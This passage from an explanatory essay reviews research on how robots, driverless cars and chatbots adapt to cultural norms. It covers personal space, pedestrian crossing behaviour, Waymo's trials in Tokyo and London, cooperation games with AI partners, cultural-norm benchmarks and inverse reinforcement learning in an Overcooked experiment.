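After one correction, the robot gives her own choice almost four times as much weight as the national average. If it had mistaken her for an Argentinian and started from 80 cm, its new estimate would be 72 cm, and the initial error of 29 cm would have shrunk to 6 cm.

An exact national figure is therefore of little use to a robot that will see the same person every day, as long as it detects when she moves and keeps the adjusted distance the next day. The care-home trial used an even simpler method. The researchers placed Pepper within about 90 cm of each resident, who could then say how close it should be, and it stayed at that distance for the session.

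Asking doesn't work everywhere. A delivery robot in a hospital corridor passes most visitors once, for a few seconds, so it needs a default. The people it passes may come from a dozen countries, and it can't know whose norm applies. It would be sensible to leave as much room as the corridor allows and to slow down for anyone who steps aside.

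## Who goes first on the road: pedestrians and driverless cars

A driverless car that misjudges who should give way can kill someone, while a robot that makes the same mistake in a hospital corridor only holds somebody up for a moment. Pedestrians and drivers usually decide who goes first without speaking, and they have to predict what the other will do, as people do in conversation.

### Gaps, speed and braking

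On a street without traffic lights, a pedestrian mostly judges the gap, which is the time before the next car reaches her. If one car is 7 seconds away on the left and another is 5 seconds away on the right, she has 5 seconds to cross both lanes. Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan*, cite a simple formula for the shortest gap a person will accept:

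gap = width of the road ÷ walking speed + safety margin

Suppose a road is 7 metres wide and a pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second and wants a safety margin of 1.5 seconds (invented figures). The pedestrian then needs 7 / 1.4 + 1.5 = 6.5 seconds to cross with that margin. The width and the speed are physical facts, but the margin depends on the person and perhaps on local custom. A survey could ask people whether they are careful, but hardly anyone could state their margin in seconds.

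A pedestrian's position is also a signal, since someone who steps up to the kerb and looks at the traffic probably wants to cross. Drivers respond mainly by slowing early or driving on. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that pedestrians rely more on how a vehicle moves than on explicit signals. A driverless car therefore signals to pedestrians by how it moves, even if its developers haven't thought about manners.

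### Crossing a virtual street in Saarbrücken and Tokyo

Zhang and colleagues used recordings of 120 people, half in Saarbrücken and half in Tokyo, who wore virtual-reality headsets and walked across a simulated two-lane street. Each person crossed 60 times, sometimes with a zebra crossing nearby and sometimes alongside virtual pedestrians. The cars drove at 30 km/h, left gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds and stopped only at the zebra crossing.

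Without a zebra crossing, pedestrians waited a median of 9.5 seconds in Germany and 12.7 in Japan. The researchers conclude that the Japanese participants chose larger gaps in traffic, although the median gap for people crossing alone was 6.5 seconds in both countries. The difference was in the shortest quarter of gaps, which went up to 4.5 seconds in Germany and 5.5 in Japan. A car at 30 km/h covers more than 8 metres in that extra second. The Japanese participants also walked slightly faster, so they didn't need the extra time to cross.

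The researchers then trained models to predict which gap a pedestrian would take, whether she would use the zebra crossing and what path she would follow. The models used information a car could observe before she stepped out, such as how long she had waited and which gaps she had let pass. The table shows how well a neural network predicted the behavior of each country's pedestrians after training on data from the same country or from the other one.

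| Prediction | Pedestrians | Trained in the same country | Trained in the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap accepted (average error) | German | 1.08 s | 1.09 s |
| | Japanese | 1.04 s | 1.05 s |
| Use of the zebra crossing (correct) | German | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| | Japanese | 94.3% | 90.9% |
| Path (average error) | German | 0.69 m | 0.71 m |
| | Japanese | 0.67 m | 0.95 m |

The average error of the gap predictions grew by only about a hundredth of a second. But that error was one second, which is large when half of the German gaps fell within a three-second range. The small increase may only mean that the models had learned little about local behavior in the first place.

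For the zebra crossing, accuracy fell by about three percentage points, which also sounds minor. But the share of wrong predictions about Japanese pedestrians rose from 5.7 to 9.1 per cent, an increase of

9.1 / 5.7 − 1 = 60 per cent

Path predictions lost the most accuracy when models trained in Germany were tested on Japanese participants. When those participants crossed directly instead of using the zebra crossing, the network trained in Germany was off by 1.38 metres, twice the error of the one trained in Japan. Much of this gap disappeared when the models were also given the positions of the cars and the zebra crossing at the moment the person entered the road. The best model, which was of a different type, then had an average error on Japanese pedestrians of 0.46 metres after German training and 0.42 after Japanese training. So the country matters most before the pedestrian steps onto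 the road, when a car also has the most time to react.

A car may not need a separate setting for each country. In a stricter test on people who weren't in the training data, models trained on both countries' data together correctly predicted whether people would use the zebra crossing 95.2 per cent of the time, compared with 94.1 per cent for separate national models. Adding a country label to the combined data lowered the figure to 94.1. When predicting the paths people would take, the label made almost no difference to the best model, but sorting people by whether they were likely to use the zebra crossing helped a good deal.

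These results all come from a simulator, where nobody could get hurt and the gaps were more evenly spread than in real traffic. The differences might be larger or smaller on a real street.

### Following other people across

Pedestrians in both Germany and Japan also followed others who crossed first, at least to some extent. When virtual pedestrians in the same experiment crossed in a risky gap of 4 seconds, the median gap that German participants accepted fell from 6.5 to 5.5 seconds. In Japan the median didn't change, but the lower quartile fell from 5.5 to 4.5 seconds. Martín Serrano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Japanese pedestrians were half as likely as French ones to be influenced by others when crossing at a red light.

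Their own experiment put 15 people in Alcalá de Henares, near Madrid, and 15 in Sydney in front of a virtual driverless car. Four virtual pedestrians waited at the same crossing. Depending on the trial, they stepped out before the car began to brake, while it was braking, or only after it had stopped.

The car had three ways of braking. In the gentle version, it approached at 18 km/h and stopped comfortably. In the other two it approached at 30 km/h, or 8.33 metres per second, and braked either hard or too weakly to stop in time. The distance a car needs to stop is its speed squared, divided by twice its deceleration:

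hard braking (5 m/s²): 8.33² / (2 × 5) = 6.9 m
weak braking (1.8 m/s²): 8.33² / (2 × 1.8) = 19.3 m

Both cars started to brake at the same point, so the second one rolled through the crossing. They had moved identically until they braked, and anyone who stepped out before then couldn't have known which car was coming.

The Spanish participants generally stepped out while the car was further away. They stepped out earlier when their companions were daring, even if the car failed to stop. The Sydney participants stepped out earlier with daring companions only when the car braked gently, and otherwise waited to see what it would do.

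A sample of 15 people in each city is weak evidence about Spain or Australia. The researchers compared 36 pairs of conditions in each city at a 90 per cent confidence level, so chance alone could produce several differences. Sixty per cent of the Sydney group had Asian origins, and the researchers say the results support the idea that pedestrians of Asian origin are more cautious. But they compared the two cities, not people of different origins within Sydney, so the caution could equally come from Australian traffic. People in both cities tended to cross with the group, which is more useful for a developer to know, because a car that detects one person stepping out should be ready for the others.

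### Values and rule-breaking in five countries

If values governed how people behave on the road, a developer could use value surveys to predict who will cross on red. Solmazer, Azık and colleagues tested this connection in *Cross-cultural differences in pedestrian behaviors in relation to values*, with 813 people in Estonia, Greece, Kosovo, Russia and Turkey. Participants rated the importance of ten basic values, which the researchers combined into four groups. Participants also reported how often they broke rules (for instance, by crossing on red), crossed without looking, got angry with other road users or let others go first.

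Conservation, one of the four groups of values, combines security, conformity and tradition. The table shows it alongside reported rule-breaking. The last column gives the share of the variation in rule-breaking within each country that all four groups explained, after accounting for age and gender.

| | Conservation (0 to 7) | Rule-breaking (1 to 7) | Variation that values explain |
|---|---|---|---|
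| Greece | 6.09 | 3.14 | 5% |
| Kosovo | 5.81 | 2.18 | 10% |
| Estonia | 5.60 | 2.65 | 4% (not significant) |
| Turkey | 4.94 | 3.26 | 3% (not significant) |
| Russia | 4.52 | 2.42 | 5% (not significant) |

Greek participants cared most about conservation values such as conformity, but reported more rule-breaking than any group except the Turkish participants. Russian participants cared least about these values, yet reported less rule-breaking than the Greeks. Within Greece, as expected, people who valued conservation more reported breaking fewer rules. A prediction based only on each country's average values would have wrongly put rule-breaking lower in Greece than in Russia.

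Even within a country, values helped very little. If they explain 5 per cent of the variation, then knowing a person's values reduces the typical error in guessing her rule-breaking by only about

1 − √0.95 = 2.5 per cent

Values predicted other conduct better, explaining 22 per cent of the variation in aggressive behaviour in Russia and 19 per cent of the variation in considerate behaviour in Kosovo. People who cared more about power and achievement reported less rule-breaking in Estonia but more in Russia, although the four groups of values together did not reliably predict rule-breaking in either country.

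Solmazer and colleagues suggest that values matter less where enforcement leaves people little choice, which would fit Estonia, where values did not significantly predict any kind of behaviour. They also suspect that people connect the same value with different acts. Both ideas are plausible, but the samples were small and differed a lot in age, averaging 48 in Estonia and 22 in Russia. More seriously, participants reported their own behaviour, and nobody watched them cross. The study therefore shows how well people's answers about their values predict their answers about their behaviour, and the link between values and actual crossing could be even weaker.

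Questions about traffic may be more useful than questions about life in general. McIlroy, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the relationships between pedestrian behaviours and traffic safety attitudes*, found that attitudes to road safety were associated with reported behaviour in six countries, most strongly in China and most weakly in Kenya. That study also relied on self-reports.

### What Waymo has done in Tokyo and London

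Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has been preparing its cars for both cities by driving them there. In April 2025, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu were about to start driving the cars manually in seven central wards of Tokyo, according to The Robot Report's *Waymo to begin testing robotaxis on Tokyo public roads* (2025). By September 2026, the cars were driving themselves with a Nihon Kotsu driver on board, according to News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027*.

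In London, Waymo (2025) announced that it intended to offer rides with nobody at the wheel in 2026. Its staff first drove tens of thousands of miles by hand, and engineers used the data to train the software in a simulated London. In April, Waymo (2026) began letting the software drive, with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo says on its London page that it is not yet offering commercial rides there. The city's first robotaxi service, from Uber and the British company Wayve, also started with a human driver, because its private-hire licence requires one. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains the rules.

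Waymo has described some of what its cars need to learn. Its head of UK policy mentioned the nuances of zebra crossings, where, Eastern Eye notes, drivers and pedestrians typically rely on subtle eye contact. In Koopman's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, the company's product chief explains that sirens and flashing lights differ between cities. He adds that when someone waves a car through a red light, it can contact a remote operator to check whether that person has the authority to do so. He had also noticed that people going to a pub want to get out at the door or a block away, depending on the time of day.

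These statements are about preparation, while Waymo's published results are about crashes. In the American cities where it operates, Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance. Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* says that the cars have "learned the streets like a local" but gives no results from Tokyo. The American results are good evidence that the cars seldom hurt people in those cities, but they don't show whether a woman at a London zebra crossing can see that a car is about to stop for her.

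The trials may not answer that question either while somebody sits at the wheel, because pedestrians can still look for a driver's face. They may look on the wrong side, though, since the test cars come from the American fleet and have their steering wheels on the left. To show that the cars have adapted, Waymo could publish how often they give way at zebra crossings and how long people hesitate before stepping out, with the same figures for London taxi drivers.

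Residents of Shoreditch have already corrected the cars once, by complaining that the cars kept reversing down a narrow street at night. The company's product chief explained that the cars had been collecting data, had enough of it and now avoided the street. Reversing there may have been legal, and the company probably could not have learned from a list of traffic rules that the neighbours would mind.

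### A habit that a car shouldn't copy

A driverless car that learns from local drivers could pick up their dangerous habits. Solmazer and colleagues cite Kosovo's 2012 road-safety strategy, which lists drivers' unwillingness to stop at pedestrian crossings among the main problems. The Kosovar participants reported the least rule-breaking of the five groups, yet Kosovo had 2.72 pedestrian deaths per 100,000 people in 2015, compared with 1.89 in Estonia and 1.66 in Greece a year later. The researchers suspect that drivers and roads are to blame rather than pedestrians.

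A model that learned to drive by imitating Kosovar drivers would learn not to stop for pedestrians. It might score well on a test of how closely it matched local practice, but it would be dangerous. A habit can be common just because drivers get away with it while pedestrians bear the risk. How often drivers do something is therefore evidence of what to expect from them, but a developer needs another reason to make it an alignment target.

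Driverless cars have a reason to copy local driving habits, because a car that nobody can predict is also unsafe. Where drivers rarely stop at crossings, a car that brakes sharply for a pedestrian may surprise the driver behind. The pedestrian may hesitate, or may trust the car and walk into the path of another car in the next lane. A motorist who keeps to 65 miles per hour where everyone expects 75 creates a similar problem. The National's *Are driverless cars the answer to London's chaotic roads* (2026) quotes a speaker who warns against driverless cars "grinding the network to a halt" but also insists that they have to be safer than human drivers.

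That is a good argument for making the car's behaviour easy to predict, but not for driving past people at crossings. Even if other drivers are likely to ignore the crossing, the car can still stop, provided they can see that it is going to. To stop gently from 30 km/h, it would have to start braking about 19 metres before the crossing, instead of 7 metres for a hard stop. In the virtual-reality experiment, participants mostly felt safer with the gentle stop than with the hard one, although the gentle car was also slower to begin with.

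To brake early, a driverless car has to predict early who wants to cross, and it will sometimes be wrong. Stopping for a man who is only waiting for a friend delays the car by only a few seconds, so it should give way when a pedestrian's intention is unclear. But if it stops for everyone who stands near a kerb, drivers behind it may start to overtake at crossings, where the car could hide the next person to step out. Better predictions of what local pedestrians will do would reduce these needless stops without making the car copy local drivers' bad habits.

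## Whether people expect human manners from machines

Drivers usually wave to thank someone who stops to let them out of a side road, and they may return the favour at the next junction. They may do neither if the car that stops is driverless and empty. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), norms often apply differently to machines than to people, and AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

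Most research on tacit norms concerns how people treat each other, so it may be a poor guide for aligning machines. An assistant could copy human manners perfectly and still annoy users who want something else from software. The difference between what people expect of each other and of machines may also vary by culture, in which case no single correction would work everywhere.

### Two games for money

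Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared how people in Japan and the United States treat human and AI partners. Attitude surveys had given mixed results. Some found that Japanese people see robots as more like humans, while others found that they view robots less favourably than Westerners do. The researchers therefore used two games in which being nice costs money.

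In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the points for each outcome.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 70 each | 0 for you, 100 for your partner |
| You defect | 100 for you, 0 for your partner | 30 each |

A player earns 30 points more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both defect, they get 30 points each instead of 70. A point was worth two yen in Japan and two cents in the United States, so a player gained about 60 cents by defecting.

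In the trust game, the players take turns. The first can end the game, which leaves both with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player. If p is the chance that she shares, a first player who only wants money should trust her whenever

70 × p > 30, or p > 43 per cent

A first player who cooperates may therefore just be making a good bet. The second player's choice is a better test of manners, because she knows her partner has trusted her and she has to give up 30 points to return the favour.

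The researchers recruited 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study, *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021). Each person played one game once, online, and knew whether the partner was a human or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had.

| | Expected a human to cooperate (%) | Expected the AI to cooperate (%) | Cooperated with a human (%) | Cooperated with the AI (%) |
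|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 48 | 45 | 41 | 42 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, US | 59 | 51 | 49 | 36 |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 82 | 70 | 66 | 56 |
| Trust game, second player, US | 79 | 83 | 75 | 34 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese players treated human and AI partners alike, while Americans cooperated less with the AI. The contrast was much larger in the trust game, where American second players were less than half as likely to repay an AI's trust as a person's.

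### What the expectations rule out

The Americans expected about as much cooperation from the machine as from a person (the eight-point gap in the prisoner's dilemma was not statistically significant), so fear of being cheated doesn't seem to explain why they defected. Mistrust can't explain the result in the trust game, because the second player already knew that her partner had cooperated. The researchers call this behaviour algorithm exploitation, meaning that people take advantage of a cooperative machine more readily than of a cooperative person.

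The earlier study also tested whether Americans like to beat machines, using a game in which a player can beat a cooperating partner only by giving up some of her own money. In this game, 80 per cent cooperated with the AI and 86 per cent with a human, which is not a significant difference. Americans seem to have exploited the machine for the money rather than for the pleasure of winning.

The evidence for a difference between the countries comes mainly from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the American gap between 49 and 36 per cent has a p-value of 0.028 on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.055, just above the usual threshold. Among players who expected their partner to cooperate, the gap between human and AI partners also didn't differ significantly between the two countries. In the trust game, the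 American result is strong enough to be significant on either test, and the gap was significantly smaller in Japan (p = 0.006).

The data show only that algorithm exploitation is smaller in Japan than in the United States, although the paper's abstract describes it as absent in Japan. Second players in Japan cooperated with the AI ten percentage points less often than with people. Karpus and colleagues calculate that their study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a Japanese effect of the size they observed across both games. Some Japanese players may well exploit machines more readily than people, but by a smaller margin than Americans do.

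The timing of the experiments is another weakness. The American data come from February to May 2019 and the Japanese data from June to August 2021, during the pandemic, which may have made people more cooperative in general. The date probably doesn't explain the main result, because Americans still exploited the AI when the researchers repeated the trust game in 2020 with new descriptions of it. But exploitation weakened somewhat in another game they repeated that year.

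A different experiment found no such contrast between the countries. In De Melo and Terada's *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* (2019), 945 people in Japan and the United States played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Participants saw a face typical of one of the two countries and believed they were playing either a person or a machine, though their opponent was always a computer script. When the face looked foreign, they cooperated with supposed humans in 41 per cent of rounds and with machines in 34 per cent, and the Japanese did not differ significantly from the Americans. When the face looked local, the gap between humans and machines disappeared.

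Both results could be right, because repeated play with a face on the screen is very different from a single anonymous choice. But de Melo and Terada show that Japanese players sometimes treat machines worse than people. The partner's expression also mattered. Players cooperated with foreign-looking partners 45 per cent of the time when the face showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them, and 29 per cent when those expressions were swapped. A developer who wants people to cooperate with a machine might learn more from how the machine responds to them than from which country they live in.

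### Guilt about a machine

After each game, players rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Japanese players who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a person (1.5), while Japanese players felt about as guilty whether they had exploited a person or an AI. Players who had exploited the AI were still happy on average, with ratings of 5.1 in Japan and 5.7 in the United States.

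Karpus and colleagues suggest that guilt may restrain Japanese players, but they call this a correlation. They asked about feelings only after the game, and the people who would have felt worst may have been left out of the comparison because they cooperated. They cite research in which Japanese people were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can feel pleasure and pain. They also consider that Japanese players may worry about their reputation even in front of a machine, or think of a human who stands to gain from its success, although nobody was paid for the AI's points.

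One possible explanation for the American side, which Karpus and colleagues proposed in 2021, is that people don't regard a machine's cooperation as a sacrifice. A machine that shares has done what its developers built it to do, without resisting a temptation as a person would, so there is nothing to repay. This seems plausible, and it would mean that a machine's politeness doesn't create the obligation that a person's does.

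In the *Philosophy* announcement from LMU, the Munich university where several of the researchers work, Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis might take off in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York. According to the paper, this depends on whether people behave on the street as they do in such games. So far, Waymo carries passengers in several American cities but not in Tokyo, so other factors evidently matter more to when a service starts. A better test would be how often people cut in front of the cars once a service is running.

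### When a robot comes too close

The games measure how people treat a machine, not how they want it to treat them. In *Making Appearances*, Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021) studied the latter by having a person or a robot break a norm.

Their 85 participants, most of them Dutch, stood in front of a "Where's Waldo" poster and searched for five characters. The researchers had removed two of the characters so that nobody could finish early. After a minute, either a stranger or a robot about 1.4 metres tall approached from the right and tried to enter what Hall called the intimate zone. Two coders then watched the video and rated the participant's reactions, such as looking anxious, smiling or stepping away.

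People reacted less to the robot (an average of 9.71 on a scale from 3 to 15) than to the stranger (11.26). The researchers suggest that people are more lenient towards a robot because they don't expect it to know the rules, much as parents forgive a small child for something they would not accept from an older one.

But participants also reacted less *positively* to the robot. Leniency could explain less annoyance, but it doesn't obviously explain fewer smiles. Perhaps the robot seemed less like company. The researchers had asked participants to ignore both the robot, described as part of the "materials", and the stranger, described as another participant. Joosse and colleagues also suggest that people could hear the robot's motor as it approached, whereas the stranger wore trainers and may have startled them. In a follow-up experiment, they found that a robot's noise can improve people's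 impression of its approach.

The result needs to be replicated. By the researchers' calculation, they needed 136 participants, and an earlier analysis of the same experiment led them to a different conclusion, which they now call premature. They didn't compare cultures, so the study doesn't show whether Japanese participants would have been equally forgiving. The result also doesn't justify letting robots stand closer to people, because participants stepped away from the robot about as much as they did from the stranger.

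### Norms to know and norms to follow

A chatbot needs some norms only for advising people. If a traveller asks how to behave at dinner in Egypt, the chatbot should explain that leaving a little food on the plate shows appreciation for the host's hospitality. Other norms, such as how politely to phrase a correction, apply to the chatbot's own replies.

*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into an evaluation. It calls the first kind human-human norms and the second human-AI norms. Some norms belong to both kinds, such as a Canadian norm against bringing up someone's wealth, relationships or politics uninvited. A chatbot can break the norm about food by telling the traveller to clear her plate, and the Canadian one by prying into her private life in its own conversation with her.

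Even when people hold humans and AI to the same norm, they may apply it differently. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people relax norms such as reciprocity with AI and may expect more deference from it than from a person, and that expectations of AI differ between cultures. For example, a Canadian who would hate to discuss her salary with a neighbour may be glad if a budgeting assistant asks about it.

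To test models, the researchers took norms from an existing collection called NormAd and generated 40 prompts for each. The prompts varied in what the user wanted, whether they nudged the model toward breaking the norm, and whether they named the country. One AI judge picked out the norms relevant to a prompt, and another decided whether the reply had broken them. The table shows how often three models broke the norms in the 2025 tests.

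| Violation rate (%) | Human-human, no country named | Human-human, country named | Human-AI, no country named | Human-AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22 | 16 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

Results varied far more between models than between the two kinds of norm. Naming the country improved Gemini's advice about human-human norms but hardly changed its own behavior. This fits the idea that knowing a norm and following it are separate skills. But the other two models don't show this pattern, and the figures come from a single run. All three broke fewer norms for Western countries such as Sweden and the United States than for China and South Korea.

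The human-AI columns measure how often a model broke rules that another model had selected for it, not how often it did something that Koreans or Swedes would mind from a machine. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that existing collections mostly describe norms between people, so the first judge had to guess which of those norms also apply to a chatbot. No human experts checked its guesses or the second judge's verdicts.

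### Respectful titles for a chatbot

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) states a similar guess explicitly. The benchmark tests whether models adapt health advice to what users reveal about themselves in earlier conversations. It has 60 invented users from six cultures, including Afghan, Chinese and Māori, who each ask 52 health questions. Its norms come from published profiles of how patients from each culture approach health care.

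Because those profiles describe patients and human practitioners, the researchers told a Gemini model to rewrite the communication norms for conversations with an AI. They wrote in the prompt that many such norms wouldn't apply "since AI is not a human". For example, people in a hierarchical culture use respectful titles for elders and authorities but might talk to an AI like a peer, so the researchers wrote that norms about titles "could be eliminated".

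The paper assumes this without citing evidence. The assumption may be a good one, since hardly anyone is likely to feel rude for not calling a chatbot "doctor". But the resulting list doesn't treat the AI as a peer. In one Chinese norm, the patient defers to the AI's advice "as an authority figure", and in a Burmese one, she hesitates to correct it. Some Afghan, Burmese and Vietnamese women are said to prefer a female-coded AI for sensitive subjects. The rewriting removed the title but kept the deference, and no patients from these cultures said whether either decision was right.

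When GPT-5.2 had seen a user's earlier conversations, it adapted to 51.7 per cent of the norms the user avoided but only 6.5 per cent of those the user followed. Without the conversations, it still scored 47.3 per cent on the avoided norms, so most of that apparent adaptation is just how it normally answers. Varadarajan and colleagues interpret this as a Western default, which is probably right for concrete practices such as halal food or fasting. For communication norms, a low score may also mean that the model failed to do something real patients don't expect of a chatbot.

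The example of titles also covers only how users are expected to address the AI. A Korean grandmother may see no need to address a chatbot respectfully and still expect it to use respectful verb endings with her. If people do expect more deference from AI than from each other, a developer who dropped respectful forms from the chatbot's replies for the same reason would remove the courtesy that matters most to her.

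Researchers could test whether people expect human manners from machines by showing them the same advice with and without a respectful form of address, and attributing it to either a human or an AI. Suppose that leaving out the courtesy lowers a human adviser's rating by 2 points in each of two countries, but an AI's by 2 points in one and 0.5 in the other (invented figures). The norm would then carry over to machines fully in the first country and by only a quarter in the second. Taarof, for example, might carry over very little. The same comparison would be useful for a system that learns manners by observing how people treat one another when they cooperate, since those observations don't show how people want a machine to treat them.

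## Learning a group's norms by watching it play

A machine can observe norms that nobody can state. If people can't report how long they pause or how close they stand, a developer could record what they do and have a program infer what they seem to care about. The program might learn manners roughly as a child does, but it could also pick up habits that nobody would defend.

One method for this is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer decides which outcomes earn a program points, called rewards, and the program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. In the inverse version, the program observes others' actions and looks for rewards that would make them sensible. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, Ng and Russell wanted in 2000 to use the method to model how people and animals learn,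 and to give machines rewards that would lead them to act well. Researchers have since used it to predict how vehicles move and to guide driverless cars.

### From actions to rewards

Suppose that a cook picks up ten onions, puts eight in her own pot and gives two to a neighbour. In a common version of the method, the program expects people to choose more rewarding actions more often, but not every time. The chance that she gives an onion away is

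e^(reward for giving) / (e^(reward for giving) + e^(reward for keeping))

The program starts with a reward of 0 for both actions, so it expects her to give away five. She gave fewer, so it lowers the reward for giving to −0.3, say, and raises the reward for keeping to 0.3. It now expects her to give away

10 × e^−0.3 / (e^−0.3 + e^0.3) = 3.5 onions

That is still too many, so the program adjusts the rewards again. It stops when the expected number is two, with rewards of about −0.7 and 0.7.

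In a longer task, the program attaches rewards to features of the situation, such as whether the neighbour has an onion. The main advantage over copying the cook's movements is that a program that had learned what she values could plan a new route if somebody moved the stove.

### Sharing onions against the clock

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a program could learn a group's generosity in this way. The researchers recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. They expected the Latino participants to help more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the country as more collectivistic.

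Two cooks in adjoining kitchens have 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as they can. Each soup takes three onions and earns its cook 10 points. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, and the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The left-hand cook can leave an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, which saves the other cook a trip but leaves the left-hand cook less time to make soup.

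Everyone played three rounds with a partner they didn't know was a computer program. The first round was in the easy kitchen, and the partner called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. The second was in the hard kitchen, where half the players, chosen at random, had a partner that left onions for them and the rest had one that never did. The third round was in the easy kitchen again.

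In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants shared 0.14, a difference of about 0.4 within-group standard deviations (Cohen's d). Most people would presumably say on a value survey that they like to help, but the survey would be much less useful for measuring how many onions they give away under time pressure.

### How much the group explains

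Knowing which group a player belonged to helps very little in predicting how much that player shared. The averages differ by 0.10 onions per soup, but the standard deviation within each group was more than twice as large. The published test statistic for the two groups (F = 11.81, with 300 people) implies that the share of the variation between players that group membership accounted for was only

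11.81 / (11.81 + 298) = 3.8 per cent

Gender may also explain part of the difference. Men shared more than women, and 48 per cent of the Latino participants were men, compared with 22 per cent of the White participants. Oliveira and colleagues describe the effect of gender both as about 10 per cent and as double the effect of cultural group, so its size is unclear. If men shared 0.1 more onions per soup than women, the higher proportion of men would explain about a quarter of the gap between the groups; if they shared 0.2 more, about half. The researchers say that the Latino participants were still significantly more helpful as a group. But they trained the AI on each group's recordings without correcting for gender, so some of the generosity it learned from the Latino group may be due to that group's higher proportion of men.

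The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in the first round. In the third round, participants whose partner had helped them in the second shared roughly twice as much as they had in the first, while the others hardly changed. If one minute of kindness from a stranger can double how much people share, 0.14 and 0.24 are unlikely to reflect fixed cultural traits.

It is also doubtful that the game measured a norm, since nobody could enforce one by reproaching a player who ignored the calls for help. The researchers didn't ask what players thought they owed their partner. They also paid everyone the same, so sharing reduced a player's points but not their pay, which the researchers suspect may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

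### What the AI learned from the players

The researchers used 2,958 recordings from the first round to train four versions of an AI player. Each recording starts when a player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it in the pot or on the bridge. They trained one version on the Latino participants' recordings, one on the White participants', one only on recordings in which players shared the onion, and one only on recordings in which they kept it.

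These recordings don't fit easily with the published averages. Players shared 476 onions and put the other 2,482 in their own pots, enough for at most 827 soups. That would make at least 476 / 827 = 0.58 shared onions per soup, far more than either group's average. Perhaps the people who shared most delivered no soup and so were left out of the averages, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The two averages are probably more reliable for comparing the groups than for measuring how generous people were.

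The AI represented each moment of the game with 18 numbers, most of them for where the player was standing and facing and the rest for where the onions were. It learned from both groups' recordings to give a high reward to onions in the player's own pot. On a scale from 0 for the version trained on kept onions to 1 for the version trained on shared ones, the reward for the other cook having an onion was 0.08 for White participants and 0.27 for Latino participants. The second figure is more than three times the first, but Latino participants shared only 1.7 times as much, so these rewards don't measure how much more one group cares about other people.

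The 18 numbers don't include the partner's call for help, the time left, the score or whether anyone had helped the player before. The AI could therefore learn only that an onion in the other kitchen has value. It couldn't learn to help when asked or to repay a favour, even if the players were following those norms.

To compare the four versions, Oliveira and colleagues calculated a sharing ratio. They took a typical path on which a player shares an onion and one on which a player cooks with it, rescaled the learned rewards, and averaged them over the steps of each path:

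sharing ratio = average reward on the sharing path / average reward on the cooking path

In an invented example, the four steps of a cooking path have rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.5. The steps of a sharing path have rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which average 0.3, so the sharing ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If the reward for an onion on the bridge rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the sharing path's average rises to 0.4 and the ratio to 0.8.

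The version trained only on shared onions had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino, the White and the kept-onions versions. This is the expected order, which suggests that the method picked up the difference in the recordings.

### New kitchens and a new game

The researchers then applied the learned rewards to six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three kitchens, more in two and about the same in one. The Latino version had a higher sharing ratio than the White version in all six, and both had fairly high ratios where sharing took fewer steps.

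This shows that the rewards, unlike a memorised route, can be used in a kitchen the AI has never seen. It is weaker evidence that the AI had learned how these groups behave. The Latino version already attached more reward to onions on the bridge and in the other kitchen, so its ratio would be expected to be higher almost everywhere. A stronger test would have Latino and White participants play in the new kitchens too, and check whether their behaviour changes as the AI's does.

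The same gap affects a more ambitious test, in which the AI had money instead of onions and could donate some to a poorer player. The researchers matched "other player has an onion" to "other player has the resource" by hand and carried over the rewards of 0.08 and 0.27. The Latino version donated more often. No people played this game, and the researchers acknowledge that if real participants behaved differently, the AI would be culturally misaligned. They cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition, a change that can't be predicted from a reward learned in the onion game.

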